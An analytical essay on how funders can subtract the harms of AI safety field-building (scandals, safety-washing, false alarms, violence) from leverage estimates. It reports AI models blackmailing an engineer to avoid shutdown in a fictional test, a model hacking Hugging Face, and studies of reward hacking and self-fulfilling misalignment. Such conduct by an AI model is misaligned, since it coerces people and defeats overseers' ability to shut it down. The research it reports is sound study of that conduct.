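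Suppose one group runs a lurid campaign that gains it 3 career-equivalents, but makes outsiders trust all fifty groups in the field a little less, at a cost of 0.1 to each. The group's own estimate is +2.9, and the total for the field is 3 − 5 = −2. The other groups probably won't notice losing 0.1 each, so nobody records the loss. (The same is true of a good name. A group that impresses officials makes things easier for everyone else, and its own estimate misses that too.)

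### The fraud at FTX

The best-studied case concerns effective altruism rather than AI safety itself. Sam Bankman-Fried had promoted the movement publicly and was one of its biggest funders when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. The movement lost some of its good reputation and, separately, his funding.

A month after FTX collapsed, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed members of the effective altruism (EA) movement. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reports that their satisfaction with the movement fell by 0.5 to 1 point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. More than 30% had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. Among 951 people who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower rating afterwards and 4% a higher one.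 Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* calls the drop significant but small. One reader disagreed that it was small, arguing that people who would rate a movement 3 out of 10 tend to leave it and stop answering its surveys, so a one-point drop is large if most answers fall between 7 and 9.5.

Few outsiders seem to have associated effective altruism with FTX. Of 233 university students who had come across effective altruism, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what the term meant or where they had heard it. Given the sample size, the true share could be about 3% to 9%. But as another reader objected, these questions would miss students who thought less of the movement and didn't say why. Asking whether they had any concerns about it would have been a better test.

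In early 2025 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults and estimated that only 1–2% really knew what effective altruism was. Between 65% and 70% of them viewed it positively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated it lower, averaging 4.4 compared with 5.6 for the rest under the survey's stricter test of awareness. FTX may explain the difference, but people who follow financial news may also be more skeptical of the movement for other reasons.

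The damage looks worse in what people did than in what they told interviewers. The movement's main newsletter gained about 290 subscribers a month before the collapse and lost about 150 a month over most of the following year. New pledges to give away a share of one's income fell by about 70%. Reduced funding for outreach probably caused some of this. The decline also didn't last. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) report in *CEA is growing again* that engagement with the programs of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) grew by 20–25% in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. But according to its strategy document *Stewardship*, CEA had deliberately put growth aside in 2024, so it may have caused part of the decline itself. The same document, written more than two years after the fraud, names the movement's brand as one of its biggest bottlenecks.

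So the scandal did real damage among insiders for two or three years and little among the general public. It is much harder to tell how much it harmed AI safety. The field kept growing through 2025, though it might have grown faster otherwise. None of these surveys focused on officials or machine-learning researchers, whose opinions matter most to the field. The 2023 compilation mentions claims that people in policy were unusually spooked, but treats those claims as plausible but unconfirmed.

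### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

A year after FTX collapsed, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out that two of the three independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in effective altruism. On the third day of the crisis, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared OpenAI with FTX, since both were hot startups run by men named Sam and both fell into crisis in November.

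Many people came away believing that directors who feared AI had nearly wrecked the industry's leading company, though the evidence for this is weak. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and published a summary in March 2024. After dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, the firm concluded that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz also rejects the idea that the dispute was about AI safety or effective altruism.

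Safety and trust aren't entirely separate, though. In May 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). A director could reasonably see that as a problem of both honesty and safety.

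The damage to the field's reputation depends more on what people believed about the OpenAI board's motives for dismissing Sam Altman than on its actual motives. The way the board acted made misunderstanding likely. WilmerHale found that it had moved in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. Even if the directors had good grounds for dismissing him, they may have made people associated with AI safety look reckless.

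Hardly anyone measured how the events at OpenAI in November 2023 affected the field's reputation. In a survey of effective altruists at the end of that year, about 4% of those who explained what dissatisfied them named OpenAI as a very important reason, compared with 13% for FTX. But the most likely harm is that founders and investors became less willing to give a board seat to someone worried about AI, which a survey of effective altruists can't detect. Researchers could look for it by comparing how many directors of leading AI companies had a background in AI risk before November 2023 with how many have one now.

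### Paid creators and the "doomer" label

For about a decade, donors worried about AI mostly tried to persuade elite institutions. Recently some groups have begun paying popular video creators to reach everyone else. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described this in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program, required creators to devote 60% of the content they made during it to AI's effects on society.

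The groups pay other channels to make videos because this can get them far more views. The videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many.

An estimate based on viewing time would count all of that as a gain, but views don't measure trust in the source. Some viewers may feel misled when they learn who paid, even if the creator disclosed it. Competition for attention also encourages exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI risk, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but a viewer who looks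 up the experiment may decide that the channel was trying to frighten people and take the next warning less seriously.

Super PACs backed by AI companies call people in AI safety "doomers", and David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Because the label covers both careful researchers and makers of sensational videos, one group's conduct can damage the other's reputation. The word may do little harm among people who already distrust AI companies.

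Nobody seems to have measured how the payments or the "doomer" label affect trust. In a simple experiment, researchers could show people the same video with no mention of a sponsor, with a sponsor named, or with a remark that "doomers" paid for it, then ask how believable it was. Asking how much they would trust a different AI safety group would also measure any harm to other groups.

### Violence

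At about four in the morning on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report that, according to court documents, he had written about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* reports that federal prosecutors allege he traveled to California to kill Altman and also tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and that new details had emerged about his mental health.

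In at least one earlier incident, in November 2025, OpenAI reportedly told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from someone who had been associated with Stop AI, a protest group.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A blog in the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The blog connects him to that argument but doesn't establish that he would have been peaceful without it, since a troubled person may find another cause. Still, anyone who tells millions of people that a few companies may kill them all should expect a very small number to consider violence. When a reader of Elias Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026) raised this danger, Schmied found it interesting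 but probably not a major worry.

An estimate should include both the physical harm and the effect on the field's reputation, which could be negative or positive. Experiments by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg on other causes found that a radical group's tactics can make a moderate group look more reasonable and increase support for it. This probably happens only when people can tell the two groups apart, which is harder if they think of everyone worried about AI as a doomer.

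The attack was sudden, so researchers may be able to measure its effect from existing data. If any pollster was asking Americans about AI safety groups that week, researchers could compare the people who answered just before April 10 with those who answered just after. The two sets of respondents should differ little except in whether they had heard the news.

### Lending the labs a good name

"Safety-washing" means using safety work to make a company look more responsible than it is. Schmied lists it as a risk because weak or misleading work may give people a false sense of security. In the replies, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called it the most significant item on the list. He accused companies such as Anthropic of recruiting naive young effective altruists whose work ends up as "little more than corporate virtue-signaling".

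A good reputation is valuable to an AI lab. Dario Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of some responsible practice. If safety researchers help a lab earn a good reputation, they may bring it talented staff, friendlier regulators and more patient customers, even if their research doesn't change how the lab builds AI.

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company getting credit for a safety promise it didn't keep. In July 2023 it announced a team to control AI much smarter than humans and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke it up. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By then OpenAI had received credit for the promise for nearly a year. Leike's departure took some of that credit away, which he could do only because he had worked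 there. Researchers who would speak up or leave if their employer broke its word are therefore less useful for safety-washing than those who would stay quiet.

Miller's charge is too broad if it covers everyone on a lab's safety team, since some have found and fixed real problems. Daniel Kokotajlo made a narrower complaint in an comment to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the labs, but sees a real risk that many are "too cozy" with the labs and avoid proposing anything that would hurt them much.

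To estimate the harm, researchers could describe an AI company to two random groups of officials, mention its safety team to only one group, and ask both how much regulation the company needs. If the group that hears about the team wants less regulation, researchers would then need to check whether the team's actual work justifies the difference. A safer company may deserve lighter rules, so only unearned trust counts as a harm.

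### Warnings that don't come true

If people keep warning of disaster and none comes, others may stop listening. Schmied doubts this matters much for AI safety, because many people in the field no longer make very confident predictions of doom and so wouldn't lose credibility.

A small calculation supports him up to a point. Suppose an official thinks it is equally likely that advocates are right or wrong about AI. If they are right, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe by 2030, and if they are wrong there is none. When 2030 passes quietly, the official's confidence in them should fall from 50% to

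(1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*).

If they had put the chance at 10%, confidence would fall only to 47%, but if they had put it at 90%, it would fall to 9%. A year without the predicted event therefore damages confidence in a cautious forecast much less than in a confident one with a date attached.

But listeners rarely do this arithmetic, and the most confident warnings tend to spread furthest. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse. It reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the model, and people have mocked the decision ever since. Many people remember this as a failed prediction, though OpenAI had only called for caution. Even the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional, so nothing that happens before someone builds superintelligence can refute it, but a casual listener may well miss the "if".

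Better evidence comes from weather forecasting. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that, other things being equal, tornadoes in the United States kill and injure more people in areas where a higher share of past warnings were false alarms. The effect may be weaker for AI, because tornado warnings are frequent and people soon find out whether they were right, but it would be surprising if there were none. Schmied's argument is a reason to expect careful advocates to do little damage, but it is less reassuring about the advocates with the biggest audiences.

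An estimate should also include credibility gained when warnings come true. The listeners who were horrified to learn that OpenAI's model had hacked Hugging Face had evidence that some of the advocates' fears were reasonable. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm can also look false afterwards. Programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug, little went wrong in January 2000, and many people concluded that it had never been a serious problem.

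### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and other present harms resent the attention that extinction risk gets. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on public debate about these risks, quotes the 2023 *Nature* editorial as calling narratives about extinction "fearmongering". It also quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims about AI risk "sound closer to a religion than research". These critics could be allies on regulation, so their hostility does damage even if they are wrong that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

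Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction in their three experiments on 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Each participant saw five news items on a single theme, except for a control group that saw none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines to read like *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

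Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they consistently rated immediate harms as more likely than existential risk. The closest result to a distraction effect came from the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, and the reported uncertainty makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

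This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make ordinary people forget about bias or lost jobs. But many critics are more worried about legislators, journalists and funders, who have limited hearings, pages and grants to give out. An official who cares about both problems may have time for only one bill. Merve Hickok, who runs an AI and civil rights nonprofit, told the Inquirer that the money going to opposing camps has polarized the field and made it harder to agree on policy just when civil rights need more attention.

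Researchers could test whether attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms by counting hearings and grants on each subject over time. An increase in both wouldn't rule out this effect, since present harms might have received even more hearings and grants without the talk of extinction. It would be better to compare committees or foundations that took up existential risk with similar ones that didn't, and check whether the first group then did less about present harms.

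### How to measure the damage

General polls are a poor way to track the reputation of a small field. If 1.5% of 5,600 people know what effective altruism is, the sample contains about 84 people with an informed opinion of it. The share of them who approve would have to change by about 15 percentage points between two such surveys before researchers could be reasonably sure the change wasn't due to chance. About 370 knowledgeable people in each survey would usually be enough to detect a fall in approval from 65% to 55%.

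It is therefore better to survey particular audiences repeatedly, such as congressional staff, machine-learning researchers and students at universities with AI safety groups. Two features of Rethink Priorities' American survey are worth copying: it asks respondents to explain a term in their own words, and it includes an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which 8% of respondents claimed to have heard of. The surveys should also ask about AI safety separately from effective altruism, and should start before a scandal, because people remember their earlier opinions poorly.

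Refusals and withdrawals can reveal damage that people won't admit to in a survey. Groups could record how often officials decline meetings, researchers turn down grants, and organizations ask them to remove a logo, along with any reason given. In the survey of effective altruists at the end of 2023, 31% said they had stopped using the movement's name while still promoting its ideas, which is striking because the respondents were the people who had stayed. A group could also invite 1,000 researchers to a workshop, naming a controversial funder in the first line of the invitation for a random half and at the bottom for the others. If 14% of the first half accept and 20% of the second, displaying the funder's name prominently is reducing attendance.

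Even together, these methods will miss some damage. Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, who has led much of the largest funder's work on AI, as saying he has heard many stories of someone who does great safety work but "really annoyed this one person". If the annoyed person runs an agency, the loss could be larger than any that a survey of a thousand people would find.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that the hardest people to survey are those who considered AI safety and turned away. It also believes that one bad impression rarely drives people off. That may be true of a dull talk or an awkward conversation, but people hear about a scandal repeatedly and from sources they trust. If the most capable people are also the easiest to discourage, an average could hide the most serious losses.

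Programs could find some of these people because they already have the addresses of applicants who never finished the form, students who dropped out after a week, and candidates who declined an offer. An outside researcher could pay 200 of them for a short interview, first asking why they left and only later bringing up scandals or the tone of the field. If 80,000 Hours is right, many of those who left with a bad impression should have come back to the subject within two years, and a second interview at that point would test this.

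## Putting the harms into the estimate

To correct a leverage estimate, a funder has to express the harms in the same unit as the benefits and then subtract them. The example below uses career-equivalents. All of its inputs are assumptions, and it doesn't describe a real program.

### A worked correction

Suppose a program causes 100 additional careers. Of these, 80 are in safety work and are worth +1 each, and 20 are in capabilities work and are worth −*h* each. The total is

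80 − 20*h*.

Counting the 80 safety careers and leaving out the 20 capabilities careers amounts to setting *h* to zero. If a capabilities career does as much harm as a safety career does good, *h* is 1 and the total is 60. The total falls to zero at *h* = 4.

If a share *s* of recruits work on capabilities and the rest on safety, this break-even value is (1 − *s*)/*s*. With the 5–15% estimated earlier for a fellowship like MATS, that is about 6 to 19. An ordinary engineer probably does far less harm than that, but *h* is an average. If one of the 20 founds a lab that does 1,500 career-equivalents of harm and the others have an *h* of 1, the average is about 76.

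If the program also has a 2% chance of causing a scandal that would lose the field 3,000 career-equivalents, the expected loss from the scandal is 0.02 × 3,000 = 60. With *h* = 1, the total is then zero.

The recruits also gave up other careers. If each of the 100 would otherwise have done work worth 0.1 career-equivalents, for example in medicine, the total falls by another 10.

To calculate leverage, the funder divides this total by the direct work that the program's staff and money could have supplied instead. If that is 5 career-equivalents, leverage is 16 counting only the safety careers, 12 after subtracting the capabilities careers, and zero after allowing for the scandal. The program has to produce more than 5 career-equivalents after subtracting harms to be better than direct work, so doing more good than harm isn't enough. The estimate for direct work needs the same correction for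 harms, since safety researchers did much of the work on RLHF.

The next table starts from the version of the estimate that includes the scandal but not the forgone careers, where the total is zero, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Better case | Total | Worse case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional careers | 100 | 200 | +60 | 50 | −30 |
| Share in capabilities work | 20% | 5% | +30 | 30% | −20 |
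| Harm per capabilities career (*h*) | 1 | 0 | +20 | 10 | −180 |
| Chance of a scandal | 2% | 0.1% | +57 | 10% | −240 |
| Cost of a scandal | 3,000 | 300 | +54 | 30,000 | −540 |

Programs measure the first two inputs, which change the total least. The ranges are my guesses, but they roughly reflect how much people know. A program can count its alumni fairly accurately, but nobody could estimate the harm from a scandal to within a factor of ten. More precise headcounts would therefore do little to improve the estimate.

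The starting values for the scandal are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary course. If fifty programs each had a 2% chance per year of causing a scandal, the field would expect about one every year. It has had perhaps two comparable scandals in ten years, the fraud at FTX and the attempt to remove Sam Altman, and neither came from a training program. Even if programs had caused both, two scandals in 500 program-years would mean a 0.4% chance per program per year. A loss of 3,000 careers is also very high for a field that had somewhat more than a thousand full-time workers in 2025. If the chance is 0.4% and the loss is 300 career-equivalents, the expected loss is only 1.2. Much higher figures could be reasonable for a national advertising campaign or an organization that relies on one billionaire.

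### Adding up harms without counting them twice

The simplest way to double-count a harm is to list it under two names. It is easy to count the same acceleration once for a lab and again for its recruits. The same can happen with scandals. If the estimated harm from a scandal includes the students it drives away, it already includes next year's smaller class. It helps to list final outcomes, such as months of acceleration or careers lost, and to write the causes under each one. Estimating the harm from each cause separately will probably count some outcomes several times.

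Programs can also share a risk. Suppose fifty of them depend on the same donor, and there is a 2% chance that the donor turns out to be a fraud, which would cause the field a loss of 3,000. Subtracting 60 from each program's estimate would remove 3,000 in total, but the expected loss is 60 for all fifty together.

Harms that tend to occur together cause a different problem. Imagine two equally likely futures for the program, leaving scandals aside. In one, AI companies are hiring heavily, 30% of recruits go into capabilities, and *h* is 3. In the other, 10% go into capabilities and *h* is 0. The averages are 20% and 1.5, which give a total of 80 − 30 = 50. But the program scores −20 in the first future and +90 in the second, so its expected total is 35. Using the averages overestimates the total because the most recruits go into capabilities when each of them does the most harm.

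A funder also learns little from an average about how the losses arrive. With the original 2% risk, the program does a net 60 career-equivalents of good in 98 cases out of 100 and a net 2,940 of harm in the other two. A funder who reviewed twenty such programs would have a 67% chance of finding no scandal, in which case they would conclude that each program does 60 career-equivalents of good. They would need to review 149 programs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one scandal, so past success is weak evidence that a program is safe.

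### Not knowing the sign

This arithmetic covers only the effects somebody has thought of. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, doubts that anyone working on AI can be confident of doing good overall. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked him whether a well-defined safety project was now about 60% likely to help, or still closer to 51%. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49", Karnofsky said. He expects the odds to get closer to even as people discover more considerations.

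Karnofsky used alignment research as an example. A new method for catching AI systems that scheme against people might draw researchers away from another approach that would have worked. It might also convince people that the problem is solved, or give some group the reliable AI it needs to seize power. He was talking about effects on the whole future, over billions of years, and agreed that 60/40 is more reasonable for someone with a narrower aim.

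If a project will do either good or an equal amount of harm, and its chance of doing good is *p*, its expected value is 2*p* − 1 times what it would be if the project were certain to help. That is a fifth at 60% and a fiftieth at 51%, which would shrink a leverage of 20 to 0.4. But direct work on AI could also do harm, and if its odds are also 51/49, field-building still has 20 times as much expected value. The uncertainty matters more when a funder compares AI with other causes. Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most important cause to work on, but uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms is a large part of why he doesn't think it leads by orders of magnitude.

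Expected value depends on the size of the good and the harm as well as their odds. The program in the worked example does good 98% of the time and still has an expected value of zero.

Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all the work on AI risk would have only a 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better, because errors in different projects partly cancel. If 1,000 equally large projects each have an independent 51% chance of helping, the chance that more of them help than harm is about 73%, and with 10,000 projects it is about 98%. The projects aren't fully independent, though. If many share a mistake, such as a wrong view about whether faster AI is dangerous, adding more projects like them won't cancel it.

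Schmied puts the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at maybe 60%. This estimate is very tentative, and a new argument could easily change it. Schmied also worries that overconfidence in the field makes people too eager to act. Some of the downsides Schmied lists would make work that looks obviously good harmful overall. For example, research on controlling AI could be harmful if a takeover by people would be worse than one by AI, or if AI systems turn out to be capable of suffering. Within two days of the list's publication, a reader had added four more downsides, including the risk that effective altruists might pass on mistaken moral views to future AI.

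Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about this problem, thinks lists like these can't settle the question. In the discussion under Schmied's list, he argued that the effects people can name are a tiny part of all the effects, and "a biased sample". People notice effects that are familiar or easy to describe, and those who run a program have reasons to notice its benefits first. Its critics have the opposite bias, and nobody knows whether the two cancel. If the sample is biased, a funder may be wrong to assume that the unknown effects resemble the known ones.

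DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, concludes that people who want to help everyone, everywhere, have no basis for ranking one strategy above another. Suppose a program's known effects add up to +50, and its unknown effects could add anything from −400 to +400. If the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, they average zero and the program is still worth +50, but DiGiovanni argues that people's intuitions aren't precise enough to justify exactly zero. If an average of −60 is just as reasonable, the program might be harmful, with a total of −10, and people have no basis for choosing between the two averages.

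Schmied disagrees and thinks people know enough to make some reasonable guesses. Part of their exchange was about whether our world is a simulation, a question on which guesses are especially weak. The argument Schmied rejects should have less force for a course whose main effects will appear within ten years.

### Warnings that end up in training data

AI risk advocacy may have a harmful effect that someone estimating its value in 2015 would hardly have thought to include. The internet text used to pretrain language models includes science fiction about murderous computers and essays by people worried about AI. If a model learns from this text that AI systems deceive people and resist being shut down, it may behave that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment (a misaligned AI is one that acts against its developers' intentions).

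Anthropic published early evidence in January 2025 in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents about whether Claude cheats on tasks by exploiting flaws in how they are scored. The documents contained no examples of cheating to copy, but training on them could make a model cheat more or less often, depending on what the documents claimed about Claude. The researchers described the work as preliminary.

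In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test with models trained from scratch. They trained four fairly small models on about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. One got ordinary internet text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. Some came from the same set as the invented documents, and others from textbooks that the documents hadn't covered.

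| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios matching the documents | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI made these models worse, but adding examples of good behavior helped far more than removing that text. Adding examples of bad behavior had a small effect overall and none on the textbook scenarios. After all four models had the same further training in how to behave, the one with extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away, though some of the harm lasted when they added the bad examples only late in training. They trained each model only once and tested it with simple choices between two options.

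OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the idea in March 2026 on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. The researchers trained copies on about 230,000 of the same documents, good or bad, and then taught them to reason, without safety training. The effect appeared in scenarios close to the documents, but was smaller. In more realistic tests, where the models chatted with users or carried out tasks, it made no consistent difference whether the documents were good or bad. On one test, the model trained on bad documents behaved better than the one trained on good documents, and OpenAI couldn't explain why.

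Two months later, Anthropic blamed internet text for a well-known failure in which some of its models, in a fictional test, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the models were falling back on expectations from their original training, "most likely" learned from science fiction. Safety training hadn't corrected this because it consisted almost entirely of chats, while in the test the model was acting on its own. One piece of evidence is that the model behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. The Next Web (2026) quoted Anthropic's researchers as blaming text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

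The experiments don't support a claim that strong. The researchers reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by adding documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI. They didn't remove the frightening stories and train the model again, so nobody knows how much those stories contributed, let alone how much advocates' essays did. The problem was also fixable. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reports that newer Claude models never blackmail anyone in this test.

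*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) suggests that training on documents can have rather superficial effects. Teaching a model to cheat on tasks can make it behave badly in other ways. The study tried to prevent this with about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model's behavior still got worse in other ways.

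AI Futures Project had already answered this charge in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which argues that later training shapes a model's behavior much more than internet text does, and that any one scenario is "a drop in the ocean". It adds that AI companies could filter the text if the effect did matter. A reader objected that, in situations its later training didn't cover, a model may fall back on characters it has read about. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail in a very similar way, so AI Futures Project was probably too dismissive of this objection. It is right about scale, though. If advocates wrote a tenth of the text that Tice and colleagues removed, and the effect is proportional, their writing would account for 1.4 of the 14 percentage points separating the first two models before any training in how to behave. Text about a particular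 model may matter more, since a later version could take the description to be about itself.

Zero is a reasonable central estimate of the effect of advocates' writing on a finished frontier model, with a small range on either side. DiGiovanni could point out that the early lists missed this effect and that its sign is still unclear after several experiments. Schmied, who left it off the main list as unlikely to be a major factor, could answer that researchers measured it soon after they took it seriously and that it seems small. This is only one example, and other effects discovered late may be larger or harder to fix.

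### Choosing what to fund anyway

Suppose a funder can support a small course or a public campaign. The course is worth 45 career-equivalents after subtracting ordinary harms, and nobody can see how it would cause a disaster. The campaign is worth 200 but has a 4% chance of losing 3,000.

A funder who acts on expected value chooses the campaign, which is worth 200 − 120 = 80. This is the only approach that uses all the estimates, and it doesn't reject a program just because something might go wrong. But if the chance of disaster is 6% rather than 4%, the campaign is worth only 20 and the course is better. Nobody can tell 4% from 6% for an event this rare. Also, when a funder compares many programs, the one with the highest estimate is often one whose harms somebody overlooked.

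The funder could instead discount every leverage claim, for example by halving it. This is easy and moves some money toward direct work. But it doesn't help the funder choose between the course and the campaign, because halving 45 and 200 leaves the campaign far ahead. A discount also applies equally to careful and reckless programs, and it can never show that a program does harm.

A funder who prefers programs with little downside would fund the course and, if the 4% estimate was right, would give up 35 career-equivalents. A funder who always chose this way would miss most of the ambitious projects, including some of the best. A program may also look harmless only because nobody has examined it closely. In policy, people often try to play safe by giving a government the power to act later without telling it what to do. Karnofsky thinks this isn't neutral, since nobody knows who will hold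 that power or how they will use it. He suggests that people who want a modest but dependable benefit consider global poverty or farm animal welfare.

DiGiovanni would suspend judgment about which option is better for the world as a whole. This avoids false confidence, but a funder still has to decide what to do with the money, and keeping it in the bank also has unknown effects. The problem also arises outside AI. Karnofsky says that if people judged malaria nets by their effects on all future generations, the odds of doing good would be close to even. A funder could still decide on narrower grounds, such as effects over the next twenty years, but could no longer claim that the choice is best for the whole future.

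Richard Ngo avoids the calculation. In *What just happened?* he recommends deciding whom to fund and work for partly by whether they will talk honestly in public about what went wrong. Honesty is easier to observe than effects on the distant future, and it gives everyone better evidence. But honest people can run harmful programs, and once funding depends on admitting mistakes, some people will do it for show.

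Expected value works well enough for most courses and fellowships, because a program can count their main harms. The odds of rare disasters are unknown, so a limit on the possible loss seems better for them. A funder might refuse any program that could plausibly do more than 1,000 career-equivalents of damage to the field, unless an outside reviewer who doesn't depend on the funder's money finds a way to reduce the danger. This rule would sometimes reject a campaign that would have done a lot of good.

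### What a funder could record

A funder could collect evidence to replace some of these guesses, but it has to start before its next grant. Once the grant is made, people remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were, and rejected applicants are hard to trace.

| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before the grant | Forecasts of additional careers, the share in capabilities work and the chance of each serious harm, plus the best alternative use of the money and the result that would end funding |
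| At selection | Contact details of applicants who narrowly missed a place, with their permission |
| One, three and five years later | Employer, team and any company founded, for participants and near-misses alike |
| Within a month of a scandal or public dispute | Declined meetings, refused grants, and people or groups that cut ties, with any reasons given |
| Every year | Any newly noticed effect, with the date, who raised it and whether it looks good or bad |

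For a program that starts in early 2027, the five-year check would come in 2032. That is late for anyone who expects powerful AI before then, so the first-year results should affect funding. If the funder forecast that 5% of participants would be in capabilities work after a year, but 20% are, the funder shouldn't wait four more years to change the program.

Funders would need to pool their records on rare harms, since few of them support close to 149 similar programs. The records should also include near-misses, such as a large donation that a program turned down shortly before the donor was arrested. Near-misses are more common than scandals, so they would give an earlier idea of the risk.

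The yearly list of newly noticed effects would be a modest test of DiGiovanni's argument. After five years, a funder could compare the new effects with those it originally forecast. If most of the new effects are harms, the original forecasts were probably biased toward benefits, and the funder should lower its estimates for new programs even before anyone knows what the next harm will be.
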